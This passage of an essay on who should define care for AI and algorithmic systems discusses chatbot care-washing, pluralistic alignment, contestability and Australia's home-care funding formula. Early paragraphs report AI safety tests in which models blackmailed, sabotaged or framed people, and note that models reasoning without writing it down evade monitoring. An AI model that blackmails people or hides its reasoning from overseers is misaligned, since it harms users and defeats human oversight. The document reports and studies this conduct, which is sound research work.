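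In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution combined with positive stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few if any of these texts concerned blackmail. The benefits persisted through later training with rewards. This is good evidence that written principles can affect behaviour in situations the text never mentions.

The same paper gives reasons for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. Some models gave different answers when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", as if they had learned facts about a character without fully adopting it. Most importantly for care, the main tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing people for crimes, so a model could pass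 all of them and still be a poor companion for a lonely woman.

By December 2026, Anthropic's own researchers sounded more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the team that studies what happens inside the company's models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their output.

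The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that narrow training carries over badly and that some methods do better. Lindsey's assessment is more recent and draws on more capable models, so it deserves more weight as a description of the current situation. For Mrs Hall, the worry is that a model might respond well to a single message about loneliness, because its training covered many such messages, but respond quite differently in the fourth month of nightly conversations. A test made up of short exchanges would not detect that difference.

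### Care-washing and engagement

Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues use the term care-washing for language about wellbeing, dignity and autonomy that disguises conduct that serves the company more than the user. They point to chatbots that flatter people and act human, which keeps people using them and has had devastating consequences for some vulnerable users. They argue that it is often more caring to discourage someone from using such a system. They also object that conversations and sensors in care settings produce data about people's health, speech and movements that companies value and people often cannot opt out of giving.

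Their deeper concern is that the meaning of "care" will change. If people come to accept that software can care, they may expect less from care and tolerate the absence of another person more easily. This could happen even if every company meant well. A council that has no budget line for conversation could cite Mrs Hall's chatbot as a reason never to add one.

The Decoder, a technology news site, makes a related complaint about how Anthropic writes about Claude. Vulnerable people already attribute feelings to chatbots, and official talk of a model's "wellbeing" and "sense of self" may encourage them. The site acknowledges that a charitable reader could see humility in this language, since Anthropic says it is uncertain what Claude is. The charge of care-washing concerns what the company does, so it doesn't depend on whether a machine can care, which a later section discusses.

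A company that defines care has a conflict of interest. It benefits if Mrs Hall comes back every night, because regular users keep paying and generate data, but she may be better off coming back less. Flat-rate subscriptions weaken the incentive a little, since each extra hour of conversation raises the company's computing costs, but it still doesn't want her to cancel. Caution can be self-serving too. An earlier, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. A chatbot that recites a helpline number whenever anyone sounds sad reduces the risk of a lawsuit and looks caring, but it may leave the person feeling dismissed.

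The companies have replies. On the engagement problem, Askell and Carlsmith write that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, and that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be like this. OpenAI has added reminders to take a break during long sessions and set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to help define healthy interactions. When it released an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI also acknowledged that its aims of helping users, preventing harm and protecting its own position "can sometimes be in conflict". These replies count for something, particularly the admissions, which a company would probably leave out of a purely cosmetic document. Break reminders are weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that was only pretending to care could easily add them.

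### Telling sincere from cosmetic use

The most informative evidence would come from decisions in which care required the company to give something up. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a chatbot, and people use the second 20% less but phone their relatives more often. A company that releases the second version has given up usage for its stated values. If it releases the first and keeps talking about flourishing, the charge of care-washing looks fair. Companies hold records of such choices, and outside auditors would need access to them.

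Auditors could also examine the reward used in training. If time spent or return visits raise an answer's score, or determine the bonuses of the staff who run the product, the company is training for engagement regardless of what it wrote in its constitution. Auditors could check how the company handles instructions from business customers as well. A developer of companion apps might pay well for a model that begs users not to log off, and the company's response would show how firm its default is.

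None of these checks would show whether users are better off, because a company's motives don't determine whether its training works or its product is useful. To find that out, independent researchers would have to follow users for months, record how much contact they had with other people, and compare them with similar people who did not use the chatbot. Based on Anthropic's own standard for reliance, researchers could also ask Mrs Hall, after a few weeks without the chatbot, whether she was glad to have relied on it as much as she did. Her answer would not be conclusive, since she might miss the chatbot even if it was bad for her, but it would come from her, whereas the model's response currently depends on a prediction of what she would endorse.

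## The view that no single definition of care should be fixed

Some writers want governments to settle what care means, while others favour professionals, people who live with care, or AI companies. Still others doubt that anyone should settle it, for two reasons. The first is that people disagree about care. The second is based on what good carers do, and would apply even if everyone agreed.

### The argument from disagreement

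Competent people will probably go on disagreeing about care, since it comes close to meeting Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. Software that applies one conception of care settles the question in practice for everyone subject to it, even though the disagreement remains unresolved. If it is wrong to end a dispute between reasonable people by technical means, definitions of care should stay plural and open to revision.

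Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) make a similar argument about justice in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*. They consider how COMPAS, the American risk-scoring program, would look under each of six conceptions of justice. A strictly capitalist version would put a price on liberty, as the bail system already does to some extent. The real program is closest to utilitarianism because it weighs one harm against another, though nobody had said so explicitly. Rydenfelt argues that when people don't state what they mean by justice, some conception applies by default.

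The premise about ending disputes is weak, because votes often end disputes between reasonable people, at least for a while. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka point out that politicians negotiate and vote until they have a working understanding of a word like "equality", which then goes into law. The losing side can campaign to change the law. So the argument gives good support for keeping a definition of care open to revision, but much less for using several definitions at once. It is strongest where a definition built into software is harder to change than a law, as when a formula is part of a supplier's contract.

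### Mol's logic of care

In *The Logic of Care* (2008), the Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol starts from practice, describing a meeting about a psychiatric patient who would not get out of bed. Most of the ethicists present thought he should be free to stay there, since he was harming nobody. One wondered whether he was well enough to choose. A retired professor of psychotherapy said that on a ward with enough staff he would send a nurse to sit by the bed and ask what was wrong. Perhaps, he said, the man's wife wasn't coming that afternoon. He thought that offering the man the choice to stay in bed neglected him as much as forcing him to get up would.

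Mol's main evidence comes from diabetes care in the Netherlands. Clinical trials can show whether keeping blood sugar low reduces later complications, but not whether the effort is worthwhile for a particular patient. What is good for that patient is "not given before the act", so the patient and the care team have to try something, see how it goes and adjust. By the time they have an answer, the illness or the patient's life may have changed. If this is right, no rule written in advance can state what good care for that person will be.

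The view that no single definition should be fixed seems right about good care as a whole, but a rule might still state part of it. Mol acknowledges that most people settle into routines, such as an evening meal at half past six, because deciding everything afresh is exhausting. A routine is a small rule that the person can drop when it stops working.

Mol's argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from disagreement, because the logic of care is itself a conception of care. Mol writes that what a patient wants is relevant but "not decisive", and many disabled activists would reject that. According to the argument from disagreement, Mol's account is one of several competing accounts and should get no special priority in shaping a system.

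### A man who refuses to be washed

Suppose Mr Bell, who has dementia, hits out whenever anyone tries to wash him. Hygiene is a reason to wash him, but respect for his wishes is a reason not to. Safety is a reason for either choice, because dirty skin can break down and holding him still could injure him or a carer.

In *Heartbreaking, Hardest Part of the Job* (Morris, McCloskey and colleagues, 2025), nursing researchers in Canada showed 18 nurses a video of a staff handover about a similar patient and asked them to reason aloud. The nurses came up with 20 ways to get him washed. Eleven would give a calming medicine or wait for his regular medication to work, ten would wait until he was comfortable with them, and eight would ask his family for help. They disagreed about what the staff in the video had done wrong. Some thought the staff had turned to sedation too soon, while others would have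 used it earlier.

However, all of them thought force would be necessary if the man had soiled himself with faeces. One nurse would not let him wait at all, others would allow up to an hour, and one didn't know.

So the nurses' disagreement had limits, which people who argue from disagreement tend to overlook. A system could fix the shared threshold and leave the rest open. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a similar structure for AI in general, with a floor of properties that a system must not violate and plenty of room above it for different values. But 18 volunteers from one profession are a weak basis for a floor, and the researchers did not ask any patients. Thresholds also vary by task. Some carers interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators Concerning Involuntary Oral Care for Individuals with Dementia* would use restraint to change a soiled pad but would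 not brush someone's teeth by force.

Mol's approach handles much of Mr Bell's case well. A carer who sits with him may learn things no rule could have told her, such as that he is frightened of the shower or that he accepts help in the morning. But the nurses overwhelmingly said that they did not have time to work this way, and washing kept falling behind other tasks. The psychotherapist in Mol's story also thought the dilemma arose only where there were too few staff. Someone has to decide how many staff a ward gets, and that requires a general rule about need. Mol's argument therefore counts heavily against software that dictates how to wash Mr Bell, but much less against a rule that gives his carers enough time.

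Adjusting to the person can also leave the aim of care unexamined. *Bathing Without a Battle*, a 2003 training video sent to more than 15,000 American nursing homes, teaches staff to adapt bathing to each resident, and trials found that residents became less agitated. In one scene a resident says she doesn't want a bath, so the aide offers her "a wash up" instead. Morris, McCloskey and colleagues (2026), in *Clean, Pleasant, Governed*, object that everything in the video can change except the goal of getting people clean, so a refusal is a reason to try another technique but never to stop. They accept that nurses must sometimes weigh infection and skin damage against a refusal. Mol would presumably want the goal adjusted too, but carers can be flexible without questioning it.

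### A running system has to return a result

The main objection to leaving care undefined is that a system will apply some definition anyway, and people cannot easily argue with one that nobody wrote down. Suppose Mr Bell's care home records washing in an app. Out of respect for the disagreement over what care means, the app's designers do not specify when his refusal to wash should stand. After he has refused for three days, the app will still either alert a manager, which treats the missed washes as a possible failure of care, or do nothing, which treats his refusal as final.

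In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) gives a more general version, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's claim that some important values have no common measure. Designers can keep such values separate and reject an option only if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Several options usually remain, and the system has to choose one by using a hidden weighting, picking arbitrarily or asking a person every time. Spizzirri objects that asking a person does not scale. This is a serious problem for a council ranking 10,000 applicants, but less so at Mr Bell's bedside, where a carer is already present.

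Defenders of open definitions can accept that every system needs an operational definition without accepting that the definition must be final. Spizzirri's objection is to closing a specification so that it is no longer revised in light of what happens when people use it. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls the alternative "provisional consensus", in which an institution makes a decision, gives public reasons, records dissent and sets out how people can get the decision revised. Mr Bell's care home might decide that the app should alert a senior nurse after three days, record that his daughter would prefer a week, and review the rule in six months.

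This answers the objection, but it means accepting that somebody has to choose the provisional definition and somebody has to hear challenges to it. The view then works better as a condition on governments, professionals, co-producing groups and companies than as an alternative to letting them define care. Whichever of them defines it, others should be able to reopen the question.

A definition isn't really provisional if nobody has to respond to objections. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, which lets people speak, from stronger powers such as a veto, an appeal to a named decision-maker, or a review that must finish before a decision can go ahead. Spizzirri's argument supports keeping the definition open less than it first appears to, because it mainly concerns increasingly autonomous AI. Spizzirri thinks closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from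 outside. A washing log is probably such a tool, so the case for keeping its definition of care open rests mostly on the disagreement about what care is.

### Ways to keep the definition open

A council could use several definitions at once. In the earlier example of two applicants for a larger care package, it could calculate every applicant's total under both sets of weights. Anyone who qualified under both would get the package, and staff would look closely at people like A and B, who each qualify under only one. The council would still have to decide those cases, but it would know that they depended on the choice of weights.

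Chatbot researchers work on pluralistic alignment, which means training models to reflect a range of human values and not just an average. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it. Suppose Mr Bell's daughter asks a chatbot whether staff should wash him against his will.

| Form | What the model should do | What the daughter might get |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Present the range of reasonable views | The case for waiting and the case for washing him now |
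| Steerable pluralism | Answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies | An answer that follows the care home's policy |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each answer as often as a chosen group of people would | "Wait" in about 70% of conversations, if 70% of nurses would wait |

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the distributional aim as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g). For a question x and a reference group g, the model's probability of giving answer y should be close to the proportion of people in the group who would give it. Each form of pluralistic alignment needs its own evidence. For example, a change in a model's answer when someone names a perspective does not show that the new answer represents that perspective faithfully.

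Overton pluralism seems best for the daughter, who can weigh the reasons herself. Distributional pluralism would be useful for predicting a survey, but it would leave the advice to chance, and three daughters in ten would hear only "wash him". Varied answers are also not enough in a long conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model should not simply agree when a user states a contested view. If it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason or was just agreeing with her.

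Local choice would let each care home or council set its own definition. A home that used AI to apply its policy would need to check how the model reached its answers, because a manager who looked only at the answers could miss that the model was applying somebody else's values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one area it examined, models with similarly accurate answers differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the intended policy.

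An expiry date would make a definition lapse unless someone renewed it and gave reasons. Delay, which normally keeps an old definition in force, would then end it. Mushkani recommends related safeguards, including regular audits, events that trigger a revision and criteria for shutting a system down. A busy council might still renew a definition without reading it, so renewal should at least require a response to recorded objections.

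Designers can also **keep disagreement among raters visible**. In one project that Mushkani describes, people compared 37,710 pairs of images of public spaces on criteria such as safety and comfort, and the designers used majority votes to train an image generator. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, but they still often favoured neither, and a majority vote discards those answers. If nurses labelled cases like Mr Bell's, the data should keep "at once", "within an hour" and "I don't know", so that whoever sets the time limit can see how much the nurses disagree or are unsure.

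**Contestability by design** means building a system so that people can dispute it throughout its life, including while designers are still choosing its data and categories. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) studied this approach for AI in public services in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, using the image of an "agonistic arena", a place for continuing contest. The approach requires explanations that include reasons, a route to human review and tools that let outsiders inspect the system. However, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a person makes the final decision, anyone challenging it also has to find out how that person used the machine's recommendation.

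Disputing a result is different from disputing the definition behind it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) identifies three grounds for overturning a result: the system used wrong information about the person, it missed evidence that should have changed the outcome, or equally well-supported models disagree about the case. All three hold decision-makers to their own standards, and the paper deliberately sets aside challenges to the standards themselves. Mr Bell's daughter could use these grounds to show that the app missed a wash by the night staff, but not to argue that her father is better cared for calm and unwashed than clean and terrified. For that she would probably need what *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) calls collective contestation, in which people join to turn personal complaints into a public dispute.

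### Costs in consistency, delay and legal certainty

Local choice means one care home might hold Mr Bell down and wash him while another leaves him alone. Such differences matter little for some tasks. A care assistant quoted in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* described a man whose family would rather let him grow a beard than have staff upset him by shaving him. Differences are much harder to defend when they determine who is subjected to force or who gets a share of the same public budget.

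Disputes also take time. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that people accept decisions when they can get an impartial reconsideration within a set time. Even a prompt review would be too slow for a man who has soiled himself, so staff need a rule they can act on immediately and a way to challenge it afterwards. Revising the rule also takes work, often from people who are already overworked. Mushkani, who proposes a framework for keeping AI systems open to revision, warns about unpaid labour and consultation fatigue, and acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that the framework improves outcomes.

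The loss of legal certainty may be the hardest problem to reduce. A carer who holds Mr Bell's hands during a wash needs to know beforehand whether she is allowed to, and cannot wait for next year's definition. Publishing several definitions could also unsettle decisions about money. If disagreement between equally good models is a ground for reversing a result, applicants or their lawyers may argue that disagreement between equally reasonable definitions should be one too, although Freiesleben and colleagues do not argue this. A council could limit the problem by naming one definition as the one in force, applying any revision only to later decisions, and publishing the alternatives for the next review. Until that review, it would sometimes have to refuse people help under a definition it already had reason to doubt.

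## Fixed rules or human judgement: Australia's home care algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used a formula to set the ongoing funding that new applicants get from Support at Home, its national home-care programme. The trained assessor who interviews an applicant cannot change the result. A year of Senate hearings and official investigations followed, which revealed a good deal about how the government settled on this rule but much less about whether people get the right amount of help under it.

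### How the tool sets a funding level

The assessor works through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, usually in person but in about 24% of cases by phone. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that officials told a Senate hearing this can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. The questionnaire includes 11 clinical instruments (ready-made tests of things like memory, mobility and depression), and the assessor uses whichever apply.

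An algorithm then uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels. According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. A separate algorithm rates how urgent the case is, which affects how long the person waits.

The funding algorithm has three layers, according to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. The first covers what the person can physically and practically do. The second covers how well help from others, such as a husband, already meets the person's needs. The third covers "compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

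The Aged Care Rules 2025, which are part of the law, set out the first two layers. The third is a set of regression equations, which multiply each fact about a person by a weight estimated from data and add up the results. The Rules do not contain these equations, so a lawyer for Mrs Hall could work through the first two layers of her case but could not calculate her final level.

The department told The Medical Republic that it was not aware of anyone using AI to conduct the assessments (*DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*). That seems fair, since the algorithm combines rules people wrote with weights they estimated. But even a simple formula can be hard to challenge if some of it is missing from the published law.

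Where the weights came from matters more than the label. Open Forum's article describes a gold standard for building such a tool, in which researchers assess many people, record the services they receive, and check whether those services led to good results. It found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need. On this account, the formula is largely condensed expert opinion, applied to everyone in the same way.

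The article also warns that the errors of the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them. They can, but they can also partly cancel out when a formula adds many answers together. They do more damage when one answer determines which later answers count.

The order of the layers therefore matters. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, who monitors the aged-care system, objects in a submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), that the algorithm gives too much weight to physical function at the start. Someone with dementia may count as independent because she can physically shower, even if it is not safe for her to do so alone.

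The earlier example of Person B, who has dementia and wanders, shows why the order of the layers matters. To use invented numbers, suppose the first layer put everyone who scored below 5 for bodily help into levels 1 to 4, and later layers could move people only within that range. Person B scored 3, so they could not be placed above level 4, however much they wandered. If a formula instead added up all the needs, a high score for supervision could make up for the low score for bodily help. How far the real algorithm can raise the level of someone like B depends partly on the regression equations.

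The Inspector-General also objects that the algorithm turns answers into a funding level without first listing the services a person needs and working out their cost. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tells applicants in its fact sheet, *Support at Home program* (2025), that their level is "based on your needs". Both statements could be accurate, because the levels might match need reasonably well on average and still leave a particular person unable to pay for the services in her support plan.

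Assessors can type notes into free-text boxes, but officials confirmed at the Senate hearing that the algorithm does not use the notes. Assessors use them afterwards when writing the support plan. If an assessor noted that Mrs Hall goes days without a conversation, the plan might recommend a social group, but her funding would stay the same.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could override the tool while the department was developing it. Work on a prototype began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. A three-month live trial began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

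The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data from the live trial. The review, which is among the department's released papers, mainly considered whether the data were fit for building a classification system that would at first run alongside funding decisions without determining them. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such systems for a period without letting them affect anyone's funding. It also noted that the department might keep a human as the final decision-maker, and called this an important consideration in its opinion. The review's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person.

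The review therefore gives the government some evidence about the quality of the trial data, but none for removing the override. It also found that assessors used the scales for incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of cases, probably because few people met the criteria. They rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The missing cognitive tests are a concern because many later complaints are about dementia, although nobody has shown that they distorted the weights.

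Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. Assessors seem to have learned about it much later. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early official guidance had promised them an override. According to talking points in the released papers, officials were to phone assessment organisations on the eve of the launch and explain that assessors must accept the algorithm's result for ongoing home support. Assessors could still override it to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but could not move someone from level 3 to level 4.

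The override button stayed in the software. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers. The department had considerable leverage over these organisations because it had awarded them contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

The department's stated reason was that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and give no discretion to approve a different level. This explains why an assessor could not lawfully depart from the result in November 2025, but it does not justify the policy, because the government had made the Rules.

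Formally, an official called an assessment delegate still makes each decision, checking the assessment and approving the funding level. Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was if they could not override the tool. Julia Atkinson, an official from the department, replied that the delegate decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers accurately represent the person being assessed. The delegate is therefore responsible for the funding decision but can vouch only for the answers it is based on.

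### The government's defence

Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told senators that under the old system people with similar clinical needs often got vastly different results, depending largely on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of packages approved nationally were at the highest of the old programme's four funding levels, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60%.

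A gap that wide suggests that assessors were applying different standards, but there are other possible explanations. People in some places may apply later, when they are frailer, or may have fewer relatives nearby. Pugh's figures are not adjusted for these differences, and they do not show which places had the right standard. If assessors in one state were too generous, those elsewhere may have been about right or too strict.

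The government could also argue that an override would favour the person being assessed over the people waiting. An assessor sees Mrs Hall struggling to get out of a chair but does not see the people in the queue, so an assessor with an override has a good reason to raise her level and hardly any reason to lower it. The Inspector-General reported that 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place at the end of March 2026. If most assessors raised levels in this way, the same budget would help fewer people.

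This seems the better argument for restricting overrides, because it holds even if every assessor is skilled and honest. The government could act on it without banning overrides completely, by asking a second clinician to approve each one or by limiting the extra money each assessment organisation can give out in a year.

### What the complaints and reviews show

Critics have called some of the tool's results "cruel" and "inhumane", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. The tool rated some people as needing less support than they were already receiving. People with motor neurone disease, which can progress very quickly, repeatedly failed to get an urgent rating, and in June 2026 the government announced a separate pathway for them. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, has publicly objected to its use as a binding formula.

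The Inspector-General heard from people whose funding was so far below their needs that they felt they had to move into residential care. These moves could also be expensive for the government. The submission puts the yearly cost to taxpayers at about A$123,000 for someone in residential care and A$30,000 for someone at home. People in residential care are usually frailer, so the gap overstates what the government would save by keeping a person at home. The Inspector-General described the evidence of poor results as media coverage and anecdotal accounts.

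Applicants can ask the department to review a decision within 28 days. At the time of the Senate hearing, the department had received about 800 requests and finalised 181, of which 24 (13%) had led to a different decision.

Later figures look worse for the tool. Liao reports 989 requests, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of them. It had changed or set aside 132 decisions and confirmed 92, while applicants had withdrawn 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. (These outcomes account for only 541 of the 606.) The department changed or set aside the decision in 22% of all finalised cases, but in 59% of the 224 cases in which reviewers ruled on the decision.

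Neither percentage shows how often the tool's results are wrong. People who ask for a review already believe something is wrong, so their cases are not typical. But many people with too little funding may be too ill to ask for one, or may not know how the tool reached its result. Reviewers must also apply the same Rules. They can presumably help someone whose assessor entered a wrong answer, but not someone whose needs the formula undervalues even when every answer is correct.

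Since 29 June 2026, delegates have been able to send a completed assessment back to the assessor for correction. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that delegates can see both the original and revised results. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change a "potential workaround" that lets the department avoid admitting there is a problem.

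It should help when an assessor has forgotten to record a fall. But it also creates the risk discussed earlier, that assessors who disagree with the result and can't override it will change their answers instead. An assessor who thinks Mrs Hall needs level 5 can now reconsider a few borderline answers and see whether the level changes. Anyone who later used the data to improve the formula would be relying on doubtful answers.

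### Robodebt and the Ombudsman

Many critics compare the tool to Robodebt, an automated scheme that Australia used to claim money back from people on welfare between 2015 and 2019. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and often spread it evenly across the year. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in the second half, when she was rightly claiming benefits. The government demanded repayment from hundreds of thousands of people, and later conceded that debts based on this averaging were unlawful. A Royal Commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

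The comparison is weak in two respects. Unlike Robodebt's averaging, the home-care formula has a basis in law. Payslips would also have shown that Robodebt was wrong about what the student earned each fortnight, but no document records how much care Mrs Hall really needs.

The comparison is more useful on transparency and appeals. The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and that a body monitor and audit automated decisions. In an internal email about the recommendation on expert scrutiny in October 2025, an official in the aged-care department wrote that experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", but acknowledged that the Rules left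 out the regression equations.

A year later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, came close to the opposite conclusion. In a report of 26 October 2026, summarised in EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and had not complied with the Royal Commission's recommendations. The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". The official and the Ombudsman may both have been right, because a formula can be simple enough for experts to check and still be a black box to anyone who does not have all of it.

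The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this, EconoTimes reported, but left open whether independent specialists could use it to reproduce people's results. Reproducing results is a sensible test of openness, because an independent statistician who can enter Mrs Hall's answers and get the same level as the department can also find out which answer kept Mrs Hall out of the next level up.

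The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received wrong ones. The department cited its 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. So the report is strong evidence that the department ran the system without enough explanation or human authority, but it does not show that the formula is inaccurate.

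The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Delegates could use the second ground to justify raising nearly any result, because more help would be in the best interests of almost everyone who applies, including Mrs Hall.

The Senate had already passed an opposition bill to restore the override in July, against the votes of the governing Labor party (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). The bill would also have required decision notices to explain how the tool was used, but it stalled when Labor moved to shut down debate (Aged Care Insite, 2026). In November, a Senate committee's interim report recommended that clinicians should be able to override the algorithm (Cedar News, *Report finds Support at Home co-payments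 should be reviewed*, 2026). *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil Science, 2026) reasonably points out that an override would not repair the faults that produced the wrong results.

The government has chosen a narrower remedy. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, building on the minister's earlier proposal to let assessment organisations refer difficult cases to the head of the department. The Inspector-General had said the minister's proposal fell well short of letting clinicians decide at the point of assessment. The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027. A route for exceptional cases could work well for rare diseases, but it is unlikely to help much if the formula undervalues something as common as dementia.

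Australia plans to use a similar approach for disability support. The National Disability Insurance Scheme has chosen the I-CAN tool to help set people's budgets. An assessor asks how often someone needs support in different parts of life and how intensive that support must be. The assessment therefore starts with support needs, which the Inspector-General says the aged-care algorithm fails to do. But someone still has to write a formula that converts I-CAN scores into dollars, and Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to amend the resulting plans. Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*, criticises both the aged-care and disability algorithms because nobody can hold an algorithm accountable.

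### Do formulas make better decisions than experts?

Psychologists have studied this question since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl distinguished between collecting information and combining it. A method of combining information is mechanical if it follows a fixed rule, so that the same facts always give the same answer, and clinical if a person weighs the facts in their head.

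In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical predictions of the same thing, such as a diagnosis or whether someone would reoffend. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in 63 studies and roughly equal in 65, while clinicians were clearly better in 8. The gap remained for experienced clinicians, and clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

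This supports the Australian design better than anything the government has said in its defence. Assessors still collect the information, which people often do well, and the formula combines it. Even a formula based on expert opinion can be useful. Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a simple model of a clinician's judgements was usually more accurate than the clinician. A formula weighs the same facts the same way every time, while people get tired and are swayed by the last case they saw.

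Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema on most Tuesdays. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Motor neurone disease is a "broken leg" in home care because it is rare and greatly changes how soon someone needs help.

Experts tend to see too many exceptions that justify overriding a formula. When Stephen Wormith and colleagues studied a risk assessment for Canadian offenders in 2012, they found that professional overrides made its predictions less accurate. Australian assessors might do better, but we can't assume they would.

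However, researchers could score these predictions by checking whether the offender was convicted again. It is much harder to check whether Mrs Hall should have been on level 5. A fall on level 3 would not prove it, because she might have fallen on level 5 too. Going without a fall would not prove that level 3 was enough, because she may still have spent the year lonely and unwashed.

A funding level depends on a prediction and a judgement about what matters. The prediction covers questions such as how likely Mrs Hall is to fall this year with six hours of help a week, and how likely with ten. The judgement about what matters includes how much public money it is worth spending to make a fall less likely, and whether her loneliness should count at all. Grove's findings apply only to the prediction, because no later event could show that the formula or the assessor was right about what matters.

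The findings support the Australian formula only weakly, even for the prediction. The formulas in those studies were tested against real outcomes, and there is no public evidence that the Australian one has been. If the experts who scored the trial cases underestimated the supervision that people with dementia need, the formula will also underestimate it in every similar case.

The government can still defend the algorithm as consistent, since that argument does not depend on outcomes, and the research is a good reason to be wary of unlimited overrides. But the research offers much weaker support for trusting the current weights, or for stopping assessors from acting on an important fact that the form cannot record.

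### What data would settle the dispute

Some of the necessary data already exist. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Aged care functional assessment and care needs* (2026) describes information on people's abilities and needs across four aged-care programmes, including the assessment tool and the system that classifies people in residential care. If researchers could link these records with hospital data, they could see what happened to people after each funding decision.

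Two assessors could test the government's claim about consistency by independently interviewing the same few hundred people. The tool would deserve much of the credit the government gives it if they usually entered similar answers. But if their answers often put the same person on different levels, the fixed formula would only be hiding the old inconsistency. The test should include phone interviews, because an assessor on the phone cannot see things like the magazines in Mrs Hall's bath.

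To test whether the formula undervalues dementia, a panel that includes clinicians and people who receive care could set funding levels for a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results. If the panel's levels were higher than the algorithm's for people with dementia but about the same for everyone else, the weights would probably need changing. The panel members should work separately at first so that any disagreement is visible. If they cannot agree, their average is a poor standard for judging the formula.

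Comparing outcomes across levels is harder, because people on higher levels are frailer to begin with. Researchers could instead compare people just above and just below a cut-off, who have almost the same needs but whose funding differs by thousands of dollars. If those just below it went into hospital or residential care much more often, that would be clear evidence that the extra money helps. This works only if assessors do not adjust answers to move people above the cut-off, so the editing function introduced in June could make the comparison unreliable.

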